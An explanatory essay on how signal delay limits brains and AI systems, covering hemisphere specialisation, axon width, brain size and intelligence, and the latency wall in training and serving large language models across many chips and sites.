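If signals take a long time to cross the brain, a task that needs many exchanges would run faster within one hemisphere. Ringo, Doty and colleagues (1994), in *Time is of the essence*, proposed that this is why the two hemispheres specialise, as they do in language. Most axons in the human corpus callosum are less than one micrometre wide. The paper estimated a delay of more than 25 milliseconds each way for an average myelinated axon between the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain.

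A single crossing between hemispheres would probably do little harm. But if a group of neurons on each side had to exchange signals ten times before producing a result, the crossings alone would take more than half a second. The large axons are faster, but there are too few to carry detailed information. Keeping the neurons for such a task in one hemisphere avoids this delay, and tasks that share neurons would tend to end up in the same hemisphere.

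The conjecture predicts strong specialisation in elephants and whales, whose hemispheres are farther apart. The comparison of 14 primates partly fits this, because the wiring on the left and right is less alike in larger brains. But axons take up space, which would favour keeping related neurons together even if signals were instantaneous. This evidence therefore can't distinguish the effect of delay from the effect of space.

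Large brains divide into more specialised areas. In Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, the neuroscientist Mark Changizi argues that this division makes up for the difficulty of connecting more neurons, and is not itself a sign of intelligence.

### How thin an axon can be

Thinner axons would let a brain fit more connections into the same space, but noise limits how thin they can be. Random molecular motion sometimes opens ion channels. One such opening makes little difference in a thick axon, but a very thin axon has so few channels that a single opening can set off a pulse.

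Aldo Faisal, John White and Simon Laughlin built a mathematical model of the individual ion channels in axons, using data from rodents and squid. Accidental pulses became exponentially more frequent as the axons got thinner, according to the journal note *Axon size matters*. Laughlin told Scientific American that axons become impossibly noisy at about 150 to 200 nanometres across. The brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six accidental pulses a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than a hundred. Laughlin and Sejnowski had earlier put the limit at about 100 nanometres. Axons wider than 500 nanometres conduct reliably, according to *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*.

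Axons in mouse cortex average 300 nanometres wide and could perhaps be made half as wide, or a third as wide at the lowest estimate. This gain could not be repeated. Halving the width of an unmyelinated axon also slows its signals by about 30 per cent, although packing the neurons closer together would make up for part of that.

### Hofman's maximum

Hofman (2014) argued in *Evolution of the human brain* that a human brain would reach its maximum processing capacity at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times its present size. He based this on how the volumes of grey and white matter vary with brain size in monkeys, apes and humans. Grey matter grows almost in proportion to the whole brain (exponent 0.985), while white matter grows faster (exponent 1.241).

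If these trends continue, the neocortex will take up a growing share of the brain as brains get larger. Hofman's figures imply that at today's human size, about 88 per cent of any extra volume would go to the neocortex and its wiring, leaving 12 per cent for everything else, such as the cerebellum and the brain stem. At around 3,500 cubic centimetres, the neocortex and its wiring would take all of the extra volume. Beyond that size the other parts would have to shrink, and at about 8,750 cubic centimetres they would disappear.

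Hofman's calculation is about volumes and doesn't include signal delay. To derive a limit on intelligence from it, he assumes that the trends among living primates continue well beyond the largest of them, that the brain keeps its present design, and that a brain with less room outside the neocortex integrates information less well. He acknowledges that new structures or greater specialisation could change the result.

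In Hofman's model, the parts of a primate's brain outside the cerebral cortex could never exceed 366 cubic centimetres, however large the primate. The same parts of an African elephant's brain weigh about 1.7 kilograms. His figure is therefore better read as a forecast for primate brains than as a physical maximum.

Hofman cites two other estimates, both somewhat lower. Prothero and Sundsten found that the total area of the openings through which axons leave the folds of the cortex would be greatest in a brain of 2,800 cubic centimetres. Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick did include the speed of axons in their model, along with the number of connections. They concluded that the best brain size was about twice the present one, and that today's human brain processes 20 to 30 per cent less than a brain of that size would. Doubling the brain would therefore increase its processing by only 25 to 43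 per cent.

### Energy, birth and ancestry

Some limits on brains, such as energy supply, don't depend on how fast signals travel. The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses 20 per cent of its energy at rest. Laughlin and Sejnowski estimate that the axons in human white matter could together carry around a terabit per second. Actual traffic is far lower because the energy supply supports an average of less than one pulse per second from each neuron in the cortex.

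Energy also affected how large human brains could evolve to be. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argues that our ancestors could sustain theirs only because cooking let them get more calories from their food. Other great apes have between 20 and 40 billion neurons and spend up to eight hours a day foraging. Her argument depends on how much an animal can find and eat in a day, so it would not apply to humans with a modern food supply. Hofman doubts that energy or heat sets the limit even now, since blood both feeds and cools the brain, and the circulation could evolve to carry more. He cites an estimate that neither would constrain the human brain until it was at least ten times as large.

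Birth is another familiar obstacle, because a baby's head has to pass through its mother's pelvis. Hofman thinks this is unlikely to set the limit either, since much of the brain's growth happens after birth.

Evolution also has to build on existing brains, so it can't replace axons with optical fibres or redesign the brain from scratch. The brains of bees, octopuses, crows and mammals look very different, but the neurobiologist Gerhard Roth says that their circuits for tasks such as vision and navigation share the same basic arrangement. This may mean that evolution has found the best way to build a brain out of neurons, but it isn't evidence about what engineers could build out of other materials.

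The physicist Vijay Balasubramanian, who studies how neurons encode information, thinks it "very likely that there is a law of diminishing returns" to adding brain cells. He told Scientific American that doubling an axon's width doubles the energy it uses but speeds up its pulses by only about 40 per cent. The 40 per cent figure applies to bare axons, in which pulse speed rises with the square root of width. Doubling the width of a myelinated axon roughly doubles its speed, and the main difficulty is the space it takes up. Laughlin also expects diminishing returns rather than a hard limit like the speed of light. Neither gives a formula relating the number of neurons to intelligence.

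### Whether larger brains are more intelligent

Across species, brain size is a poor guide to intelligence. A cow's brain is more than a hundred times the size of a mouse's, but cows do not seem any cleverer. Researchers have often used the *encephalization quotient* instead, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. Humans score highest, but capuchin monkeys score higher than great apes, whose behaviour is more flexible.

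Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, tested a different explanation, that intelligence depends on the number of neurons. They measured the brain of one adult male African elephant. It weighed 4.6 kilograms, about three times as much as a human brain, and contained 257 billion neurons, compared with 86 billion in a human. But 97.5 per cent of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex had twice the mass of a human's but only 5.6 billion neurons, about a third of the 16.3 billion in a human's.

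Herculano-Houzel and colleagues concluded that the number of neurons in the cortex could explain why humans are more intelligent than elephants. On this view, extra brain tissue helps only if it adds neurons to the cortex. The elephant's cortex had about 3,700 neurons per milligram of grey matter, compared with 21,000 in a human's. Lower density also puts neurons farther apart, which slows communication between them. The elephant has both fewer cortical neurons and slower communication, so the comparison can't show which matters more.

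The huge number of neurons in the elephant cerebellum probably has more to do with the animal's body than with its intelligence. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that these neurons process signals from the trunk and very low-pitched sounds. *Larger brains and relatively smaller cerebella in Asian elephants* (2025) also suggests a link with the trunk. Relative to the brain, the cerebellum is about 15 per cent larger in African elephants than in Asian elephants, and the two species grasp objects differently.

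Mortensen and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the neocortex of the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons, roughly twice as many as a human's. If the estimate is right, humans do not rank first by number of cortical neurons alone. Pilot whales might be more intelligent than people suppose, or intelligence might depend more on how neurons connect and how quickly they communicate than on how many there are. Roth and Ursula Dicke favour an explanation that combines neuron number and speed. No intelligence test is equally fair to whales and people, so these comparisons rest partly on impressions of behaviour.

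Researchers can at least give people the same tests. *Genes, Cells and Brain Areas of Intelligence* describes an analysis by Pietschnig and colleagues of 88 studies with more than 8,000 participants, which found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence. (A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.) *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports that a re-analysis of the same data found a correlation of 0.31 for healthy adults, and 0.39 when it included only studies with better intelligence tests.

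Larger samples give similar or slightly lower figures. Nave and colleagues (2019) found a correlation of 0.19 among 13,608 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study. They used a short test of verbal and numerical reasoning, and *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* describes UK Biobank's original tests as relatively unreliable, which would weaken any correlation. A later UK Biobank sample of 18,426 people gave a correlation of 0.276.

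Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in test scores that is associated with brain volume, about 4 per cent for the lowest figure and 15 per cent for the highest. With a correlation of 0.24, someone whose brain is larger than about 84 per cent of other people's would on average score less than 4 IQ points above the mean. The correlation doesn't establish that the extra volume causes the higher score. Men have larger brains than women on average, with little or no difference in average intelligence. Human brains also vary in size over a narrow range, so the correlation is of little use for predicting the intelligence of a brain twice the normal size.

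Some evidence suggests that fast communication matters too. The psychiatrist Edward Bullmore and collaborators found that, among 29 healthy people, working memory was best in those whose brain areas communicated most directly and quickly. The study was small and could not show that faster communication caused the better memory.

### Nerves compared with light

In chapter 3 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how large a brain or machine could be if a signal had to travel between any two parts and back within 10 milliseconds. His limit for a biological brain, with signals travelling at up to 120 metres per second, was 0.11 cubic metres. For an electronic system with optical links, it was 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, about the size of a dwarf planet.

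A nerve signal at that speed covers 0.6 metres in the 5 milliseconds available each way. A ball 0.6 metres wide has a volume of (4/3)π × 0.3³, or 0.113 cubic metres, so the first figure is right. Light in empty space covers 1,500 kilometres in the same time, and a ball that wide has a volume of 1.8 × 10¹⁸ cubic metres, about three times Bostrom's second figure. That figure matches signals travelling at 70 per cent of the speed of light, which is close to their speed in glass fibre. With either volume, the machine could be more than a billion billion times as large as the brain.

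The brain's maximum is too high because it leaves out the space that fast axons need. Signal speed in an axon rises by 5 metres per second for each micrometre of width, so an axon would have to be 24 micrometres wide to reach 120 metres per second. About 400 million such axons, each 0.6 metres long, would fill the ball and leave no room for neurons. Optical fibre doesn't have this problem because its signal speed doesn't increase with thickness. If a machine's width doubles, a link across it needs twice as much fibre, but a myelinated axon would need eight times the volume to keep the same delay.

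The human brain is only about an eightieth of Bostrom's maximum size, yet it doesn't meet the 10-millisecond standard. The delay that Ringo and colleagues calculated implies a round trip of more than 50 milliseconds on an average fibre between the temporal lobes. People still have unified minds, so a mind working at human speed can evidently tolerate longer delays than Bostrom's example allows.

A faster mind would tolerate less signal delay. Loosemore and Goertzel infer from the slowness of neurons that machines could think much faster than people, but speeding up a machine's parts also raises its delay ratio. If one step is a neuron's pulse, which lasts about a millisecond, a round trip of 50 milliseconds takes 50 steps. For a signal in optical fibre to cross a machine and return in 50 steps of one nanosecond each, the machine could be no more than about 5 metres wide. That would give it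 some 50,000 times the volume of a human brain, but it would be far smaller than a dwarf planet.

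## Training one AI model on hundreds of thousands of chips

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, contains billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Most of them are in large matrices, arranged in a sequence of layers. Developers set the parameters by training the model on text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model predicts each token from the ones before it.

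Training happens in steps. In each step, the chips run a batch of tokens, often several million, forward through the layers to get predictions. They then work backward from the errors, one layer at a time, to calculate the gradient, which has one number per parameter for how much a small change to that parameter would have altered the errors. The chips use the gradient to adjust all the parameters slightly, then start the next step with the changed model.

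Some of the work in training must be done in sequence, because each layer needs the output of the layer before it and each step needs the parameters that the last step produced. The rest can run in parallel, and it has to because one chip would be far too slow. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. An H100, a widely used AI chip made by NVIDIA, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so training Grok 4 on one H100 would have taken about 16,000 years.

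Engineers divide the work in four ways. In *data parallelism*, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch, and the groups combine their gradients once per step. In *pipeline parallelism*, different chips hold different layers and pass their results to the chips holding the next layers. In *tensor parallelism*, several chips share the matrices within a layer and must combine partial results after every one or two multiplications. *Expert parallelism* suits models whose layers consist of many separate "experts", with different chips holding different experts. Each token uses only a few experts, so in every layer it has to travel to the chips that hold them and back.

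Large training runs split the work in several of these ways at once. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives the example of Falcon-180B, whose developers split the data 64 ways, the layers 8 ways and the matrices 8 ways, and so used 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 chips.

### Where extra chips stop helping

In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) built what seems to be the first full model of how far training can scale across chips. They assumed that a run must finish in three months and use about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a rule of thumb for getting the best model from a given amount of computation. They used a program to search for the fastest way to divide each run among the chips. The program ignored breakdowns, so the results are somewhat optimistic.

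Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found two limits. The lower one, at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for H100s, is where *utilisation*, the share of the chips' arithmetic capacity that does useful work, begins to fall. They set this limit where utilisation drops below 80 per cent of what a single chip can sustain.

This limit comes mainly from bandwidth. A bigger run needs more chips to finish in the same three months, so each chip gets a smaller piece of each matrix. Halving the width of two square matrices cuts the arithmetic needed to multiply them to an eighth, but cuts the data movement only to a quarter. Below a certain size, the chip spends most of its time fetching numbers. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications and additions in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its main memory, so it needs matrices with at least about 900 rows and columns to keep its arithmetic units busy. The links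 between chips set a similar minimum.

Faster chips don't necessarily raise the limit. In the model, the limit was slightly higher, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, for the A100, the H100's predecessor. The H100 does arithmetic much faster, but NVIDIA hadn't sped up its memory and links by as much.

Past this first limit, a developer with enough money could keep adding chips and put up with the waste. The second limit, the *latency wall*, comes at about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. At that size, the serial part of the work alone takes three months, and adding chips can't shorten it.

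### Deriving the wall

The derivation needs only a few lines. Suppose a model has N parameters and trains on 20N tokens, in batches of B tokens. The number of steps is then 20N/B. If the whole run has to finish within a time t_train, each step can take at most

t_train × B / (20N)

There is also a shortest possible step. In the simplified model, each layer requires two matrix multiplications one after the other, and the chips go through all the layers twice, once forward and once backward. With n_layer layers, this makes 4 × n_layer multiplications in a row. Each takes at least t_latency, the minimum time to do a multiplication and share the results, however small a piece each chip has. The run is possible only if

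4 × n_layer × t_latency ≤ t_train × B / (20N)

Rearranging gives the largest model that can finish in time:

N ≤ t_train × B / (80 × n_layer × t_latency)

Epoch AI calculates the largest model that could be trained in three months, assuming 120 layers, batches of 4 million tokens and a minimum time of 9 microseconds. The shortest possible step is then 4 × 120 × 9 microseconds, or 4.3 milliseconds. Three months is long enough for about 1.8 billion such steps, which would process 7,300 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model would have about 360 trillion parameters, which Epoch AI rounds to 400 trillion.

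Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, so training a model with N parameters on 20N tokens takes 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², FLOP. For 400 trillion parameters this is about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, which would take the equivalent of 2.5 billion H100s running at full speed for three months.

Because the total depends on N², the limit is sensitive to every number in the formula. Halving the latency or extending training from three months to six quadruples the computation that fits. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph stress that their estimate could be off by a factor of ten or a hundred.

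### How much of the delay is due to light

Half of the 9 microseconds is the overhead of starting and finishing a task on the chip, which doesn't depend on distance. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph timed matrix multiplications on an A100 and found that even tiny ones took about 4.5 microseconds because of this overhead. They allowed about another 4.5 microseconds for the network.

A signal takes 5 nanoseconds to travel through each metre of glass fibre, so it could cover 900 metres in 4.5 microseconds. Chips that share a matrix are usually in the same server, about a metre apart, and nearly all the delay between them comes from electronics and software.

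The table compares light's travel time with the total delay for four kinds of exchange, not counting the time to send the data itself. The distances in the first two rows are assumptions, and the last two rows are cases described below.

| Exchange | Distance | Light travel | Whole delay | Share due to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining results within an eight-chip server | 2 m | 0.01 µs | 9.2 µs | 0.1% |
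| One message across a large hall | 100 m | 0.5 µs | about 1.5 µs | a third |
| Round trip between two data centres in different states | 2,000 km | 10 ms | 21 ms | about half |
| Once through a proposed network of 23 sites | 4,800 km | 24 ms | 24.6 ms | 97% |

The 9.2 microseconds come from a 2024 analysis of AI scaling by Epoch AI. Adding the 4.5 microseconds for the multiplication gives 13.7, so the formula's figure of 9 microseconds is somewhat optimistic. On a standard network, each doubling of the number of servers adds about 10 microseconds more, because messages pass through another layer of relays. When 16 servers work together on a matrix, the total is about 50 microseconds, including 40 from the relays, even if the servers stand side by side.

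Epoch AI's analysis still placed the wall between 2 × 10³⁰ and 2 × 10³² FLOP, because it also assumed larger batches and a nine-month run. The two estimates differ in almost every assumption, so their rough agreement is partly luck.

Relativity therefore accounts for very little of the delay that sets the latency wall today, and engineers have room to reduce the rest. They could connect servers directly to their neighbours instead of through relays, or put more chips in each server. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think a tenfold cut is perhaps the most that technology like today's allows, since each exchange would then take only a few times as long as fetching a number from a chip's own memory. Such a cut would raise the wall a hundredfold. But according to Epoch AI, latency has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware.

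Distance would start to matter in a machine big enough to reach the wall. If each cubic metre of racks performs 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, as we assumed for the geometric bound, the machine would need 2.5 million cubic metres of racks. Stacked solidly, they would form a cube 136 metres wide, which light in fibre would cross in 0.7 microseconds. On one floor, in racks two metres high with no aisles, they would stretch 1.1 kilometres, and the crossing would take 5.6 microseconds. But only chips that share a matrix have to exchange results after each multiplication, and a designer can put those next to each other.

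### The critical batch size

The batch size could change more than any other number in the formula. Doubling the batch and halving the number of steps would halve the serial work. This works well up to a point called the *critical batch size*.

A gradient calculated from a batch of tokens is an estimate, much like the result of an opinion poll. It is noisy when the batch is small and improves with more tokens. Once the estimate is good, further tokens add mostly redundant information, and the chips do extra work for a step that is hardly more useful.

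Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, use a formula for this trade-off that OpenAI researchers proposed in 2018. To reach a given quality with a batch of B tokens, a model needs

D = D_min × (1 + B / B_crit)

tokens in total, where D_min is the number it would need with very small batches and B_crit is the critical batch size. At the critical size, training takes twice the minimum number of tokens and twice the minimum number of steps. With batches ten times larger, it takes 11 times the minimum number of tokens and 1.1 times the minimum number of steps. The developer has cut the number of steps by 45 per cent and pays for five and a half times as much computation.

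The critical size rises as the model improves during training. A small sample of text is enough to show what is wrong with a poor model, but as the errors become subtler, it takes more text to tell them apart from chance.

How fast the critical batch size rises for larger runs matters a great deal. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that it grows as the sixth root of the computation, so a run a million times larger could use batches ten times larger. This was a theoretical guess, and they called for more research. Larger models also usually have more layers, which offsets the benefit of larger batches. In past practice, the number of layers has grown at nearly the same rate as the assumed batch size, so the two roughly cancel in the formula.

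Newer measurements are more favourable. Hanlin Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that the critical batch size grows as the number of training tokens to the power 0.47. Bergsma and colleagues used a different kind of training setup and also found roughly square-root growth, with the critical batch size depending on the number of tokens and not on the size of the model. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the square root of the number of tokens grows as the fourth root of the computation, so a run with a million times more computation could use batches about 30 times larger.

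The table shows how various changes would move the point at which utilisation begins to fall for three-month runs on H100s. The Zhang row is Epoch AI's calculation, and the others come from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph.

| Assumption | Utilisation falls from about |
|---|---|
| H100s and links as sold | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| All delays a tenth as long | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Links between servers as fast as those within them | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
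| Shorter delays and faster links together | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| Batch size grows as Zhang and colleagues found | 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Batch size grows as the cube root of computation | 3 × 10³³ FLOP |

The cube root in the last row comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider it rather optimistic. Shortening delays gains little unless links also get faster, while faster links help much more if delays are shortened too.

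A larger critical batch size also raises the latency wall. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* extrapolates from Bergsma and colleagues to a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens for a very large future run. If that figure replaces 4 million in the formula and the number of layers stays at 120, the largest possible model grows 275-fold and the computation about 76,000-fold, to around 10³⁶ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph got a similar figure, 3 × 10³⁶, for their most optimistic case, and noted that such a run would use more energy than the world consumes in a year.

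The limit might be at 10³¹ FLOP or too far away to matter, depending more on how neural networks learn than on the speed of light. The extrapolation is long because Bergsma and colleagues checked their results on models such as one with 3.3 billion parameters trained on about 100 billion tokens, and the future run would use 20,000 times as many.

Developers could also make models wider and shallower, since adding width creates parallel work and adding layers creates serial work. Researchers know little about how much this would reduce quality. Epoch AI mentions experiments in which removing up to half of a trained model's middle layers degraded it only slightly, which suggests that some models are deeper than they need to be.

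### How close today's runs are

Grok 4, released in July 2025, was trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 1/40 of the computation at which utilisation would begin to fall on H100s, and 1/40,000 of the original estimate for the latency wall. Later runs have probably been larger. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, starting from Grok 4, the largest runs would reach the point where utilisation begins to fall in late 2027 and the latency wall in early 2032.

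The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. A single training run given all of it for three months, at a typical utilisation of 30 per cent, would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or about a sixth of the first limit. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data centre to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, which would bring such a run to nearly half the limit.

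But the limit of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP is for H100s in servers of eight. Newer systems link 72 chips at full speed within one rack, which brings them closer to the faster links in the table, and the newer results on batch size raise the limit further. So utilisation probably won't collapse in 2027. Money may well be a tighter constraint than latency. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

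### Shorter cables

Some builders already design data centres around signal delay. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* describes the company's Fairwater data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta, each of which can connect hundreds of thousands of chips in a single network. It calls the speed of light "a key bottleneck" in connecting the chips closely. The buildings have two storeys so that engineers can shorten the cables by placing racks above one another as well as side by side.

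Dense packing makes heat the next problem, as it did with the Cray-1. Each Fairwater rack draws about 140 kilowatts, and liquid flowing through cold plates on the chips carries the heat to one of the world's largest cooling plants.

The second storey saves less time than Microsoft's description might suggest. If a one-storey hall were 300 metres wide, the same racks on two floors would fit into a building about 210 metres wide. A signal crossing it would travel through 90 metres less fibre, saving 0.45 microseconds. That helps, but a single exchange within one server already takes about 9 microseconds. Microsoft says shorter cables also cost less and improve bandwidth and reliability, which may be better reasons for the design.

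### Training across several sites

The same company has laid a dedicated fibre network between its sites, because the largest training jobs are outgrowing the power and space available in any one building. At first sight, this conflicts with its practice of building upwards to save half a microsecond, because signals take milliseconds to travel between the linked buildings.

NVIDIA measured how much a long link slows training. It trained a model of 340 billion parameters on 3,072 chips, first in one data centre and then with the chips divided equally between two, in Chicago and in Ashburn, Virginia. The sites are about 1,000 kilometres apart, and a message took 21 milliseconds to make the round trip, compared with the 10 that light would need in a straight fibre. Training across both sites ran at over 96 per cent of the single-site speed.

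This worked because NVIDIA's engineers limited which exchanges crossed the long link. They kept tensor and expert parallelism within each site because these need constant exchanges, and used data parallelism between the sites because it combines gradients only once per step. The chips at each site first added up their own gradients, then the sites exchanged the totals, and each site passed the result back to its chips. The software also sent the data in chunks while the chips were still calculating, so much of the delay did not slow training.

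Epoch AI designed a much larger training run that would use 10 gigawatts of electricity. Few places could supply that much power to a single site, so the design spreads the chips over 23 sites in the eastern United States, next to gas power plants with spare capacity, and connects the sites with 4,800 kilometres of fibre. In about 100 days, the chips would train a model on 2,000 trillion tokens, using 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

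With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, the run has about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. At the end of every step, the sites must combine their gradients. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel through the network, and the switches add less than one. Sending the gradients adds nearly 200 milliseconds, even over links with 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. The whole exchange takes about 220 milliseconds, less than 5 per cent of the step. Epoch AI estimates that the fibre and switches would add less than 1 per cent to the cost of building the data centres.

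The design depends on the large batch. With batches of 4 million tokens, the same run would have 500 million steps of only 17 milliseconds each, which is less time than light needs to get through the network. Distance hardly matters with batches of 1.1 billion tokens, because a loop of fibre around the equator would add 200 milliseconds, or about 4 per cent, to each step.

Measured against a one-gigahertz clock, the 23-site network has a delay ratio of 24 million. But the sites don't need each other's results at every tick, so the delay should be compared with the time between exchanges. In the training of Falcon-180B, each chip spent about a millisecond on a typical matrix multiplication, and combining the results within a server involved a delay of around 10 microseconds, or 1 per cent. In the 23-site design, light travel takes half a per cent of the time between exchanges. Delay is a similarly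 small share of the time in both cases, although the server is about a metre wide and the network is thousands of kilometres long, because how often the parts have to exchange results matters more than how far apart they are.

Epoch AI assumes in its design that engineers have already solved the hardest problem, which is coordinating the chips within each site. The limits that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated mostly arise there. Epoch AI also expects companies to prefer single large sites as long as they can get enough power, because long networks have more points of failure and need permits in several states.

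### Exchanging results less often

Developers can try to reduce how often chips exchange data. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced a method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". Several groups of chips each start with a copy of the same model and train it on different text for many steps without communicating. They then average the changes each copy has made from the shared starting point, use the average to update the shared model, and continue training from the new version.

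The copies drift apart between exchanges, so each group calculates its gradients from a slightly different model, and the result differs from that of ordinary training. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that DiLoCo's developers found only a small loss in performance with up to 500 steps between exchanges. Exchanging every 500 steps cuts the data sent between groups by a factor of 500.

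The loss grows with the number of groups. Going from one group to eight has about the same effect as cutting the training computation by a third. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 groups would need six times as much computation as a single connected cluster to match its result. Nobody has tested this at anywhere near that scale.

Google researchers have since removed much of the remaining waiting. In a later version, the groups exchange one piece of the model at a time and continue training while the data travels. But every group still has to keep pace with the others, so one broken chip can delay them all. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. Each group trains at its own speed and sends its changes to a central program, which combines whatever has arrived without waiting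 for the rest.

The model was divided into 24 pieces, and the groups of chips exchanged one piece per step, so each piece was exchanged every 24 steps. A model with 5 billion parameters trained on eight separate groups averaged 69.8 on language tests, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training. On tests with images, it scored 58.8, compared with 58.7 for ordinary training. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

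These results look better than a one-third loss of computation, but they are consistent with one. A modest change in computation may barely affect test averages, and the newer method also exchanges data more often than every 500 steps. Douillard, Rush and colleagues report that the method compares better with ordinary training as models get larger, but their largest model had 9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have.

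One of their experiments tested the effect of not waiting for every group, using a small model trained on a mixture of faster and slower chips. When the central program waited for all eight groups, the chips were busy 84 per cent of the time and the model scored 54.4 on language and 37.6 on images. When it went ahead as soon as it had results from any one group, the chips were busy all the time, but the scores fell to 51.4 and 25.7. Adding a short grace period, so that slightly late results could still count, brought the scores back to 55.3 and 37.0 with no loss of working time.

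The method also handles breakdowns, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph left out of their model. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. In simulations of such a cluster, ordinary training spent 58 per cent of its time on useful work, even when it could continue without the broken parts, while training with eight independent groups spent 88 per cent.

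*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports a test over real distances. The team trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Each of Epoch AI's proposed links would carry more than a million times as much. Training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional exchanges over the same links. Other researchers are loosening the connection further with *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, in which the groups only have to agree approximately on the shared model after each exchange.

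Some kinds of training need little communication between machines. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts takes much of the computation, and different machines can work on different problems, using a version of the model that is a few steps out of date. According to Epoch AI, the company Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-2 model this way with more than 800 machines connected over the internet. As developers spend more of their computation on this kind of training, a smaller share of their total computation needs a tightly connected machine.

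None of these methods removes the serial work. Within each group, the chips must still compute the layers in order, exchange results after nearly every multiplication, and finish one step before starting the next. DiLoCo makes it practical to spread the groups across a continent, but each group's chain of steps takes as long as before. To move the latency wall, developers need larger useful batches, shallower models or faster exchanges between neighbouring chips.

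## How quickly one large AI model can answer

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. Chips pass the newest token through all the model's layers in order, using stored results for the earlier text. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one and adds it to the text, and the chips start again at the first layer. They can't start on the tenth token until the ninth has been picked, because a different ninth token could change everything after it.

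Answering is much more serial than training. In training the whole text already exists, so the chips can process millions of tokens in each pass through the layers. They can also process a user's question all at once. But the model generates its answer one token at a time, and each token needs its own pass, so a 1,000-token answer from a model with 120 layers means running 120,000 layers one after another.

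### Memory and exchanges

To produce each new token, the chips have to read the model's weights (its parameters) from memory. A model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. An H100 could do the arithmetic for one token in 0.14 milliseconds, but reading the weights at its memory speed of 3.3 terabytes a second would take 42 milliseconds, even if they all fitted on one chip. This limits the chip to 24 tokens per second. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same calculation to phones. A phone whose memory delivers 77 gigabytes a second can run a small model of 4 gigabytes at no more than 19 tokens per second, which is about what phones achieve.

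Splitting the weights across N chips divides the reading time by N, but the chips then have to combine their partial results. Each layer has an attention block, which draws on the earlier text, and a feedforward block, which processes each token separately. According to *A Switch-Centric In-Network Architecture for Accelerating LLM Inference in Shared-Memory Network* (2026), the chips typically exchange results after each block, and all of them have to wait until the exchange finishes. If the model has L layers and an exchange takes a time t, the minimum time per token is

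weights / (N × memory bandwidth) + 2 × L × t

With 120 layers and 9 microseconds per exchange, the second part is 2 × 120 × 9 microseconds, or about 2.2 milliseconds. The model could then produce at most about 460 tokens per second, even if reading the weights took no time.

### The best number of chips

Extra chips shorten only the first part of the formula, and they usually lengthen the second, because it takes longer to combine results from more chips. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, worked out where the balance lies. The simplest version of his model assumes four exchanges per layer, since a large group of chips has to cut the matrices both lengthwise and crosswise. Each exchange involves √N chips in a ring, and each hop between neighbours takes a microsecond. The time per token is then

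L × 4 × 1 microsecond × 2(√N − 1) + weights / (N × memory bandwidth)

The table applies this formula to the 70-billion-parameter model, which has 80 layers, on H100s.

| Chips | Exchanges | Reading weights | Time per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 ms | 42 ms | 24 |
| 8 | 1.2 ms | 5.3 ms | 6.5 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 2.6 ms | 1.6 ms | 4.3 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 5.8 ms | 0.4 ms | 6.2 ms | 162 |
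| 1,000 | 19.6 ms | 0.04 ms | 19.6 ms | 51 |

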